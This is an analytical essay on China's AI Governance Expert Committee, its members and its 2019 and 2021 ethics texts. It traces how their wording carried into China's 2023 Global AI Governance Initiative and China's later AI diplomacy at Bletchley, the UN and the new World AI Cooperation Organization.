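# China's AI Governance Expert Committee and China's International AI Diplomacy

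## The Committee, its members and the makers of Chinese AI diplomacy

The National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (the Committee) is a small advisory body that China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up in early 2019 to study how the country should govern artificial intelligence. Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, chairs it. The Committee is best known for its eight principles for "responsible AI" (the 2019 Principles). Translators also call it the "Specialist", "Professional" or "National Governance" Committee.

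In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), China's statement of how the world should govern AI. In July 2026 the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that China had promoted, came into being in Shanghai. Over the same years Xue and another member, the AI researcher Zeng Yi, became well known in international discussions of AI risk. It is hard to establish whether the Committee writes, or at least inspires, what Chinese diplomats say about AI, partly because there is little public record of its work and partly because its best-known members hold many other posts.

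### Founding and mandate

The Committee grew out of the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in 2017 and the science ministry led. New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of the 2019 Principles with a short introduction, dates the Committee's founding to March 2019. *China issues 8 principles for AI governance* (Liu 2019), a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, dates it to February. The decision to form the Committee may have come in February and its first meeting in March.

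Xue described two tasks at the time: to research policy recommendations on AI governance and to identify areas for international cooperation. The second gave the Committee an international role from the start, though a much more limited one than negotiating. In May 2019 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said that the Committee was drafting principles, and the Committee published them on 17 June. It had some input from outsiders, including Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI scientist, who reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

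Members were open about wanting a foreign audience. In *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019), Zeng said that some 40 countries and international organisations had already issued guidelines on AI and that it was "crucial for China to be a part of the conversation". Li Renhan, another member, focused more on domestic policy, saying that experts should work with legislators and entrepreneurs on timely rules that still left "room for exploration and growth".

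The Committee gives guidance and cannot make rules, so Liu overstated its role a good deal when he called it "the AI branch of the Chinese government". Its second major text, the 2021 Ethical Norms, addresses everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, and sets out six basic requirements and 18 more specific ones. The translators' introduction to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the Norms include no means of enforcement and no penalties. The science ministry posted the Norms on its website, which gave them some official backing, but a company that ignored them broke no law by doing so.

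### The seven members

New America lists seven members in June 2019, five from universities and research institutes and two from companies. The academics were Xue; Li Renhan of Shanghai University; Huang Tiejun of Peking University; Gao Qiqi of East China University of Political Science and Law; and Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhou Bowen came from the e-commerce company JD.com and Yin Qi from Megvii, which is known for facial recognition. By 2026, Zhou was director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, one of the few Chinese institutions that do serious work on testing advanced models.

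Xue is a policy scholar, not a computer scientist. He earned a doctorate in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University in 1991, taught at George Washington University, and returned to China in 1996 to join Tsinghua, where he helped run the School of Public Policy and Management from 2000 to 2018, in the later years as its dean. His research covers crisis management, global governance and science policy. He is now dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, an international graduate school, and heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance. Schwarzman College's biography, *Lan Xue*, also lists an adjunct professorship at Carnegie Mellon and a non-resident fellowship at the Brookings Institution in Washington.

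Zeng has a technical background. He is a professor at the Academy's Institute of Automation, where he works on brain-inspired AI and on AI ethics and safety. He is also the founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, established in February 2025. He sits on the AI committee of China's national science ethics body and has advised several United Nations agencies.

Xue's current role on the Committee is the best documented of the seven. Schwarzman College lists his chairmanship as a current post, as do CGAIG's *Xue Lan* (2026), a biography posted in July 2026 by a governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, and Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*, a newsletter profile from the same year. SCAI's *Yi Zeng* (2025), a speaker's biography from a Singapore conference on AI, still listed Zeng's seat in April 2025.

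Zeng's own list of posts, BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups*, dates his Committee membership "2019-", with no end date. This is limited evidence that he is still a member, because people add new posts to such lists more readily than they remove old ones. The same list gives no end date for his deputy chairmanship of a World Internet Conference working group on AI, though it also includes his co-chairmanship of the larger committee that the conference founded a year later. No comparable evidence shows whether the other five members have stayed or left.

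Xue does not always use the title either. He signed his article in the newspaper *Guangming Daily* on 15 October 2026, *推动全球人工智能治理制度构建* ("Advancing the construction of global AI governance institutions") (Xue, 2026), with only his Tsinghua posts. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026) appeared in *People's Daily* that August, and when the Fudan centre reprinted it, the centre introduced Xue as a dean and a member of its own advisory board. I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), his institute's account of an April 2026 event on Capitol Hill where he spoke, gave only his university post.

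This could mean that the Committee has become inactive and that Xue no longer finds the title useful. It could equally be convention, since professors usually write under their employer's name. The biographies from the summer of 2026 suggest that his term has not formally ended, but they don't show that the Committee still meets.

The committee's activity since 2021 is hard to see. The Ethical Norms, of 25 September 2021, appear to be its last major text. Matt Sheehan's 2026 guide to the Chinese bureaucracy, *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, describes how in 2023 the committee's parent ministry became the office of a revived Communist Party commission on science and technology and took a smaller part in domestic AI regulation. The ministry had led the early push for compulsory ethics reviews in sensitive fields of science, including AI, but the industry ministry was in charge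 when the government turned these into a final regulation in 2025. The committee probably has less to do now that its ministry no longer leads on the rules.

### Two bodies with similar names

The science ministry has another AI committee, which is older and much larger. In November 2017 it announced a New Generation AI Strategic Advisory Committee of 27 people under Pan Yunhe, an engineer, to advise on the country's major AI projects. Profiles of the members by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, show 17 academicians of China's two national academies and five company representatives. Xue was one of only two members listed simply as professors. The two committees are easy to confuse because their names and membership overlap. The 2019 Committee deals with ethics and governance, while Min Wanli, an industry member of the 2017 committee, described its task as strategic guidance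 to the government, above all on developing the AI industry.

The other source of confusion is the Specialized Committee on AI, a newer body that belongs to a different part of the state. The World Internet Conference, an annual gathering in Wuzhen hosted by China's internet regulator, launched it in November 2024. In the *South China Morning Post* article *Wuzhen Summit*, Jiang and Cao (2024) described it as a new Chinese "AI advisory body", with Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, as chief expert. It has about 170 members, including some from abroad, such as the British computer scientist Wendy Hall. According to China Daily (2024), it works on standards, safety and governance, and industry development.

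Part of the Wuzhen committee's purpose is to promote China's views abroad, so a reader who mistook it for the 2019 Committee would greatly overestimate the 2019 Committee's diplomatic role. The two are easier to confuse because Zeng belongs to both. China Daily (2025) reported that in June 2025 he presided over a seminar of more than 20 experts on a draft framework for global AI safety. He did so as co-chair of the Wuzhen committee, so the seminar is not evidence of the 2019 Committee's activity.

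### Who makes China's international AI policy

The Communist Party's top leadership holds power over AI in China and has spread that power among several people. Asia Society's July 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, describes this as deliberate, with Xi balancing senior leaders' portfolios rather than putting all of AI under one chain of command. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, oversees the internet regulator through one Party commission, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and technology through another.

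Below them, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs leads on AI diplomacy. According to Sheehan, the ministry's Department of Arms Control coordinates the subject, and the department's head has the title of coordinator for AI affairs. The department's section of the ministry's website also includes a page, *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, which collects seven documents from November 2022 to September 2025, including the 2023 Initiative. This doesn't prove that the department drafted them, but AI diplomacy is plainly based in a different ministry from the one that founded the Committee.

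The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules on AI. Sheehan judges that it has little experience dealing with foreign officials on technical questions. The Ministry of Science and Technology advises the leadership on where the science is going and funds large projects. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, seems to have coordinated AI policy across the ministries since ChatGPT's release. The government never announced that role, and Sheehan warns that parts of any account of who does what are informed speculation.

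The academics still have influence. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) observe in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that academics in China are often the main channels for policy ideas and frequently advise senior Party leaders. The Foreign Ministry can set out broad principles on safety and sovereignty, but the Asia Society judges that it lacks the technical capacity to assess the risks of particular advanced models and "depends heavily on outside experts and think tanks". The Asia Society's example is Xue's institute at Tsinghua, whose honorary dean, Fu Ying, is a former vice foreign minister.

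Xue also advises the government more directly as a counsellor of the State Council, one of a group of outside experts whom the cabinet appoints to advise it. Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council. A counsellor has no vote and no department, but his advice can reach the top of government without passing through the science ministry or any committee it has set up. If one of Xue's ideas appeared in a Chinese position paper, readers could not tell from the paper whether it had come through the Committee, the counsellorship or the institute.

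### Official diplomacy and Track II

Diplomats distinguish official talks between governments, known as Track I, which can commit a state, from talks that cannot. When China and the United States held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. According to Sheehan, the other Chinese participants came from the Party's foreign affairs commission and four more government bodies, including the science ministry and the internet regulator. He lists no participants from universities or expert committees.

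Track II dialogue brings together scholars and former officials who speak for themselves. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of a typical example, a four-day meeting in Beijing in October 2025 that was the eighth in its series. Former officials and experts from academia, think tanks and industry talked off the record, then published points they agreed on. Despite its title, the document bound neither government.

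The tracks are less separate in practice than on paper. A professor who speaks for himself at a Track II meeting may brief a ministry the week after, which is often why foreign participants come. Sheehan describes the trade-off they face. The Chinese experts who are best at talking to Americans often have little power at home, while those with power often have neither the experience nor the wish to talk. The Asia Society makes a similar point about China's AI safety experts, including Zeng and Zhou. It says that none has formal authority to negotiate, but that they are the most likely source of the working-level expertise that official talks will need.

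### How the Committee and the diplomacy could be connected

The Committee's texts may have supplied wording for the 2023 Initiative. Sheehan writes that some principles from the science ministry's expert committees have continued to influence the Initiative's language. If he is right, the Initiative should contain phrases or ideas distinctive of the Committee. A shared phrase is not enough evidence if it is also common elsewhere. For example, both of the Committee's texts refer to a "community of common destiny for humanity", but this is a slogan of Xi's foreign policy that almost any Chinese official document might include.

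Members may instead advise the officials who make the policy, perhaps without affecting the wording. Evidence of this would be something like a briefing, a request from a ministry or a place on a delegation. Because Xue has many other ways to reach officials, the evidence in his case would also have to show that he advised them through the Committee.

Or the same people may appear in both places because few scholars know the subject and have the state's trust, so a ministry that wants a governance committee and a foreign host who wants a Chinese speaker both turn to them. Zeng's list of posts fits this explanation, since it dates both his advisory role on a University of Cambridge project on the risks of artificial general intelligence and his seat on a World Economic Forum council from 2018, the year before the Committee was set up. The careers of people outside the original seven fit it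 too. Singer and colleagues count Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, alongside Xue as the leading figures behind China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. People could clearly take part in these discussions without a seat on the Committee, though a seat may still have helped those who had one.

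## What the Committee's texts and China's 2023 Initiative have in common

If the Committee's wording made its way into Chinese diplomacy, it should appear in the 2023 Initiative. The Initiative is still China's standing position, and China sent the text to a UN science commission as recently as November 2025, in its *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025). Any comparison has to start from the Chinese texts, because translators have rendered the same phrase differently in English, and in one case this makes a change of translation look like a change of policy.

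### The documents

The 2019 Principles take up barely two pages in the Chinese original. The Committee asked everyone involved in developing AI to follow them:

1. Harmony and friendliness: AI should serve humanity's common well-being, and nobody should misuse it.
2. Fairness and justice: developers should remove bias and protect the interests of the people AI affects.
3. Inclusiveness and sharing: AI should help the environment, poorer regions and disadvantaged groups, without data or platform monopolies.
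4. Respect for privacy: people should have a say in how others use their data and be able to withdraw permission.
5. Security and controllability: AI systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and resistant to interference.
6. Shared responsibility: developers and users should answer for what they do and warn people of risks.
7. Open cooperation: countries, disciplines and organisations should work towards an international framework.
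8. Agile governance: those in charge should find and fix problems promptly as AI develops, and keep studying the risks of more advanced systems.

The Committee wrote the 2021 Ethical Norms to put these principles into practice. The Chinese text has 25 articles and is more detailed than the principles. For example, suppliers must tell users when a product contains AI and plan for emergencies, including how to compensate for losses. The Committee also made itself responsible for interpreting the Norms and guiding their implementation.

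The 2023 Initiative is addressed to states. The official English version, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a short preamble and eleven points. About half have a clear counterpart in the Committee's texts: those on the purpose of AI, risk management, privacy, bias, ethics and international consensus. The others mostly concern relations between states.

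A fourth document came between the Committee's texts and the 2023 Initiative. Xinhua (2022) reported that on 16 November 2022, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, submitted a paper on AI ethics to a meeting in Geneva on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This was the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022). The Foreign Ministry's web page of AI positions includes this paper but neither of the Committee's texts.

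### Where the wording matches

| Subject | 2019 Principles | 2021 Ethical Norms | 2022 position paper | 2023 Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AI | Common well-being, provided that society is safe and human rights and interests are respected | Well-being, human rights and humanity's basic interests | Common well-being of all mankind | Almost the same as 2019 |
| Bias | Five stages, from data acquisition to application | Data collection and algorithm development | As in 2021 | The same five stages as 2019 |
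| Personal information | Against any theft, tampering, leaking or other illegal collection or use | The same acts, in a different sentence | Against illegal collection and use | The 2019 clause without "any" |
| Oversight of AI systems | Auditable, open to supervision, traceable, trustworthy | These four, plus verifiable and predictable | Verifiable, regulatable, traceable, predictable, trustworthy | The same four as 2019 |
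| Human control | "Controllable" | AI always under human control | AI always under human control | The same phrase as 2021 |
| Agile governance | Yes | Yes | Yes, with tiered management | Yes, with tiered management and risk testing |
| Ethics and accountability | Accountability mechanism | Accountability mechanism and limits on managers' power | Ethics first, accountability, "power boundaries" | Close to 2022 |
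| National differences | Respect for each country's principles and practices | Not mentioned in the clause on cooperation | As in 2019 | Respect for differences in policies and practices |
| Monopoly | Against data and platform monopolies | Against monopolies that disrupt the market | Not mentioned | Against technological monopolies that disrupt supply chains |
| Exclusive groups of countries | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Opposed | Opposed, along with "ideological lines" |

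The two texts are especially close on bias. In 2019 the Committee wrote that developers should remove bias during data acquisition, algorithm design, technology development, product development and application. The Chinese text of the Initiative lists the same five stages in the same order, differing only in the word for "and". It then adds examples, such as bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. The clause on personal information and the four qualities that AI should have match just as closely.

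These matches are informative because the Committee had changed its wording by 2021. It had cut the stages of bias to two and expanded the four qualities to six, and the 2022 paper stayed close to the newer versions. A text based only on the 2021 Norms and the 2022 paper would have been very unlikely to reproduce the 2019 lists. The 2023 Initiative probably drew on the 2019 Principles or on another document that had copied them.

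The Initiative's first point also appears to combine two of the 2019 Principles. It takes its goal and conditions from the first, then ends with a line about keeping AI on a course that benefits human civilisation, which closely resembles the end of the eighth.

The Initiative also draws on later texts. Its preamble has a phrase about AI governance frameworks, standards and norms with broad consensus that is identical in Chinese to one in the 2021 Norms; the 2019 version has the extra word "international". The Initiative's point on ethics follows the 2022 paper nearly clause by clause, from accountability mechanisms to a timely response to ethical concerns at home and abroad.

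The 2022 paper draws heavily on the 2021 Norms. For example, both call for complete, timely, consistent, standardised and accurate data, as well as emergency mechanisms and compensation. Lecture slides from TU Wien in Vienna also trace most of the paper to the Norms and to a government opinion on science ethics. But the paper includes a mechanism for withdrawing permission to use personal data, which is in the 2019 Principles and not in the Norms. Officials were therefore already drawing on both of the Committee's texts a year before the Initiative.

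### From "controllable" to "human control"

In 2019 the Committee treated control mainly as a technical property. It said that AI systems should become more controllable and reliable, and that developers should build the capacity to assess and manage the systems' safety. It did not explicitly require that humans stay in charge.

Under the Committee's 2021 Norms, in CSET's translation, people have the right to refuse an AI service, to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time and to "terminate AI system operations at any time". The passage ends by requiring that AI always remain under human control. These rights give that control a practical meaning for individual users.

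The 2022 paper kept the requirement but dropped those rights, and asked governments to impose the duty on organisations that develop AI. The Initiative does much the same. Its sixteen Chinese characters on human control are identical to those of 2021, but they now appear in a sentence about what developers should do, between data accuracy and system traceability. The change suits a document about advanced AI, where the worry is more that nobody can stop the system than that a customer can't opt out. It also makes the phrase vaguer, since the Initiative doesn't specify who must be able to stop what.

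### What China added, and what changed meaning

The Committee wrote very little about relations between states. In the Initiative, China asks AI providers to respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they serve, and opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' affairs. It asks all countries, and major powers in particular, to be prudent about military AI. It supports open-source AI, a larger voice for developing countries, and talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* points out that the Initiative made sovereignty a principle in its own right, whereas in a speech at the UN Security Council that July, China had mentioned only the need to fit regulation to each country's conditions.

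Much of this came from other parts of Chinese diplomacy. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had already published a paper on military AI, the *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The complaint about drawing "ideological lines" also appears in China's submission on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation, but there it concerns digital governance in general. The 2022 paper also opposed exclusive groups.

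Both the Committee's texts and the 2023 Initiative object to monopoly, but they mean different things by it. In 2019 the Committee was concerned with competition and said that companies should not monopolise data or platforms. The 2021 Norms treat monopoly the same way, in an article on respecting market rules. In 2023 China opposed the use of "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to create barriers and disrupt the global supply chain for AI. This complaint is about foreign governments rather than large companies, and almost certainly about American export controls on advanced chips. The Chinese text is a little harsher than the official English version, which omits the word "maliciously" both here and in the sentence on exclusive groups.

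The word's meaning had begun to shift before 2023, and Zeng, a member of the Committee, was among those who used it in the newer sense. *China responsible on AI ethical governance* (Zeng, 2022) defended the position paper's opposition to exclusive groups by arguing that no "rich or ideological group or club" should monopolise AI.

The wording on power also changed, though less obviously. The 2021 Norms include an article on the proper use of authority that was meant partly to restrain officials. Under it, those who manage AI, including regulators, should define the limits of their powers and not infringe people's rights. The 2022 paper and the Initiative refer instead to the responsibilities and "power boundaries" of AI-related entities in general, wording that could apply mainly to companies.

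The change from "human rights" to "the rights and interests of humanity", by contrast, happened only in English. The 2019 Principles and the Initiative contain the same Chinese words, 尊重人类权益, literally respect for humanity's rights and interests. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers 'Governance Principles' for 'Responsible AI'* (2019) translated them as "respecting human rights", as did the English version that appeared in China the same day, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). In 2023 the Foreign Ministry chose the more literal "rights and interests of humanity".

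The case for a retreat between 2021 and 2023 is stronger, because the Initiative omits the standard Chinese term for human rights, 人权, which the 2021 Norms use. But China did not drop the term from its AI diplomacy. The Chinese government's 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, uses it in asking states to respect human dignity and human rights.

### The texts of 2024 to 2026

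The Committee's most recognisable phrases became rarer in later documents, but the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) kept the Initiative's goal of safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. So did the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025. The Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf published the plan's official English version as *Global AI Governance Action Plan (Full Text)* (2025).

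The Action Plan has thirteen points, and most are about spreading and using AI: computing infrastructure, clean energy, data, open-source communities, industry, public services and help for developing countries. Only one is mainly about safety. In Xinhua's unofficial English translation, *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence (full text)* (2025), that point includes risk testing, tiered management and ways to trace AI services. The translation still mentions bias and privacy, but it doesn't include the five stages, the terms "agile governance" or "human control", or the list of theft, tampering and leaking.

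Both terms reappeared a year later in the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference where governments signed the agreement to found WAICO. The Chinese text, Xinhua's *2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议主席声明（全文）* (2026), puts agile governance, tiered management and the exact sixteen characters on human control in one sentence, in the same order as the Initiative, which is therefore more likely the immediate source. The statement also repeats, almost word for word, the Initiative's passage on terrorists and organised crime, which draws little on the Committee's texts. It drops any mention of bias, and adds a request for leading AI companies to fit their models with guardrails and a call for clear limits on what AI agents may decide.

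### Which matches count

Earlier international principles could explain why the documents cover similar subjects. In May 2019, a few weeks before the Committee published its principles, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles which also cover well-being, fairness, transparency, security and accountability. Liu noted at the time that some of the Committee's eight points resembled proposals from universities and institutions around the world. Within China, the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, also from May 2019, contain similar language about human civilisation and the benefit of all mankind.

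None of this explains the shared sentences. The OECD's principles divide the life of an AI system into design, data and models; verification; deployment; and operation, so a drafter who borrowed from them would not have ended up with the Committee's five stages.

Standard official language explains more of the overlap. The *Opinion on Strengthening Science and Technology Ethics Governance*, which the central offices of the Party and the cabinet issued in March 2022, lists "ethics first" and "agile governance" among its basic requirements for all science and technology. The Committee had used "agile governance" three years earlier and may have helped to make it official, but by 2023 a drafter could have found it in many places. The 2017 plan that led to the Committee's creation had already called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable, so that wording didn't originate with the Committee.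 Respect for national differences is too common in Chinese diplomacy to be strong evidence of the Committee's influence.

The five stages of bias, the full clause on personal information and the return to the four qualities of 2019 are matches distinctive enough to count as evidence. The opening sentence and the phrase on frameworks with broad consensus add to that evidence. Human control is weaker evidence because the idea is common worldwide, but the 2021 Norms used the exact wording before the 2022 paper or the Initiative did.

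Direct copying and shared drafters are harder to tell apart, because an official copying from the 2019 Principles and a Committee member helping with the draft could write the same sentence. Zeng's article, which he signed as a member of the Committee, is the closest thing to testimony from a member. He wrote that parts of the 2022 paper drew inspiration from China's experience, and named both of the Committee's texts among the national guidelines behind it. He also stressed that the paper's values followed an international consensus and agreed with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. He did not claim that the Committee had drafted any of the paper.

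Accounts of who presented the Initiative also give no sign that the Committee or its ministry wrote it. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), citing the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the internet regulator released it. Geopolitechs' *The Chinese government briefed foreign media on its "Global AI Governance Initiative"* describes officials from the regulator and the industry ministry explaining it to journalists. Neither account mentions the science ministry, though the people who present a text may not be the ones who wrote it.

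The Initiative repeats the four qualities from the Committee's 2019 text and has no user rights. Committee members drafting it in 2023 would probably have started from their latest version, which includes six qualities and rights for users. The older wording therefore slightly favours the explanation that officials treated the Committee's texts as approved language and copied what they needed.

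## What the official record shows: Bletchley Park, the United Nations and Shanghai

From 2023 to 2026, vice-ministers, ambassadors, the foreign minister and Xi spoke for China on AI. Committee members could also have served on delegations or in international posts for which Beijing had put them forward. But of the seven original members, only Zeng clearly took part in these events, and he spoke for himself.

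### Bletchley Park and the later summits

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It was the first large meeting of governments on the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Xi had announced the 2023 Initiative two weeks earlier, and China used the summit to promote it. According to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening plenary. The Chinese delegation also called for a larger voice for developing countries and planned talks with individual governments.

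Wu's ministry had founded the Committee, and it spoke for China on AI more prominently at Bletchley Park than at any other major event. But the best-known line of Wu's speech did not come from the Committee. Horsfall's *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* quotes Wu's call for countries to share AI knowledge and make the technology public "on open source terms". This repeats almost word for word a sentence in the Initiative, one of the passages China added in 2023. The ministry may have taken the leading role because Britain's science secretary, Michelle Donelan, hosted the summit, and a vice-minister of science was a natural counterpart.

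Britain's published list of participants names organisations, not people. It includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zeng's employer, under academia and civil society, separately from the Chinese government. The Academy is too large for that entry to show that Zeng attended. If he did, Britain counted him among the academics rather than as part of China's delegation.

Britain and China gave different impressions of the second day, when ministers from a smaller group of countries met. The Japan Times reported that Britain had not listed China among the "like-minded" participants, that China was missing from the group photograph, and that British officials would not say why. China's science ministry then said that Wu had attended the ministerial meeting. Horsfall wrote that Chinese officials were at Bletchley on both days but that Britain did not invite them to a public meeting on AI's safety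 and security risks. The two governments' statements could both be true if Wu joined a closed session and Britain kept China out of the public part of the day.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories recognised that frontier AI could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". China's response to the later summits varied:

- In Seoul in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement, in which 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks.
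- In Paris in February 2025, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended as Xi's special representative. China endorsed the statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, made its debut at the same summit.
- In Delhi in February 2026, both China and the United States endorsed the declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations behind it, and found no concrete commitments in it.

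After Bletchley, China supported the broad statements about sharing the benefits of AI but did not sign the one that dealt most directly with dangerous capabilities. One missing signature does not prove a policy, but it does mean that China's approval of the Bletchley text, often cited as a sign that Beijing takes frontier risks seriously, did not extend to the next text of that kind.

### The United Nations

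On 18 July 2023, three months before Xi announced the Initiative, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI. Britain, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting. Zeng, a member of the Committee, briefed the Council along with Secretary-General António Guterres and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic. Zeng, who was not speaking for China, asked for human control over all weapons that use AI and suggested that the Council set up a working group on AI for peace and security. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, gave his government's position, setting out five principles that began with putting ethics first.

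Zhang Jun also sent the Initiative's full text to UN Secretary-General Guterres in his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang, 2023) and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document. It became A/78/565. Zhang filed it under five agenda items, including technology for sustainable development, cybercrime and the treaty against biological weapons. He credited the Initiative to Xi and mentioned neither the Committee nor the science ministry.

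Three days after the date of the letter, Guterres named the 39 members of his High-level Advisory Body on AI. The two members from China were Zeng and Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing. Governments could suggest candidates, so the Chinese government may have supported Zeng's appointment, but members served in a personal capacity.

Zeng's seat on the UN advisory body was probably the most influential official role that any Committee member has held in international AI governance. In September 2024 the body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue between governments. UN member states agreed to both that month in the Global Digital Compact, and the General Assembly later established them. As one of 39 advisers, Zeng helped to design two institutions in which China now takes part. He exercised any influence he had through the UN, and did not need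 the Committee or a Chinese ministry to do so.

China's largest contribution at the UN has been on capacity building, which means helping poorer countries get the computing power, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI. On 1 July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on the subject without a vote. China's new ambassador, Fu Cong, introduced it, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. That September, Foreign Minister Wang Yi followed with an action plan.

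The Committee had written in 2019 that AI should help poorer regions, but this is weak evidence that it influenced the resolution, because governments in general care about capacity building. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the consultations before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the other groups chose safety. A Chinese diplomat looking for a popular subject at the UN could probably have chosen this one without the Committee's advice.

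The new scientific panel has 40 members. *UN Unveils 40 Candidates for the International Scientific Panel on AI* (Yao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) identifies the two Chinese nominees as Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Institute of AI, and Wang Jian of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Neither was on the 2019 Committee; Wang is the chief expert of the Wuzhen committee. The UN set the panel up to be independent, so Beijing did not simply choose these two. But if the 2019 Committee had become China's usual source of experts for international work, at least one of its members would probably be on the panel.

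The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 member states were invited. The scientific panel presented its first report there. Tanner and colleagues relay one of its findings, that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

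At a separate UN event on AI, which began in Geneva on the second day of the dialogue, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative to pool methods for testing large AI models. This was practical work on a point in China's 2023 Initiative, which called for testing by level of risk. But the Academy is a research institute of the industry ministry and has no formal tie to the Committee.

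### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025 at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua reported in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) that Wang Yi signed for China. The agreement tasks WAICO with promoting international cooperation and governance so that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. It also commits WAICO to a "people-centered approach" and to the purposes of the UN Charter. These terms are compatible with the 2019 Principles and with most other statements on AI from the past decade.

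Xi opened the 2026 conference the next day. Five national bodies organised it with the Shanghai government: the science, foreign, industry and education ministries and the National Development and Reform Commission. The science ministry, which is the Committee's parent, therefore still had a part in China's AI diplomacy, though a smaller one than at Bletchley.

Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Ethiopia also signed. Ethiopia's government said that joining reflected its commitment to international cooperation on AI (Xinhua, *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership*, 2026). No Western country signed. A week later, at a closed discussion that the Brookings Institution,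 a Washington think tank, helped to run, some speakers said that few African countries had taken part. Stan's count is the better guide on this point, since 10 of the 29 founders is a large share.

Membership appears to have grown since. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post about a Foreign Ministry briefing, puts the number of founding members at 38 and reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement by early November. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China would now work on getting WAICO running and on practical help for developing countries.

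Observers disagree about WAICO's origins and purpose. Guterres, who attended the signing, called it a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Tanner and colleagues see an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure for AI governance". Each view has support in the documents. WAICO shares the Initiative's aims, with the same emphasis on developing countries and on equal rights for all states, but its form departs from the 2023 text. In the Initiative, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an institution to govern AI. Three years later, it founded an independent organisation with its own members and its headquarters in Shanghai.

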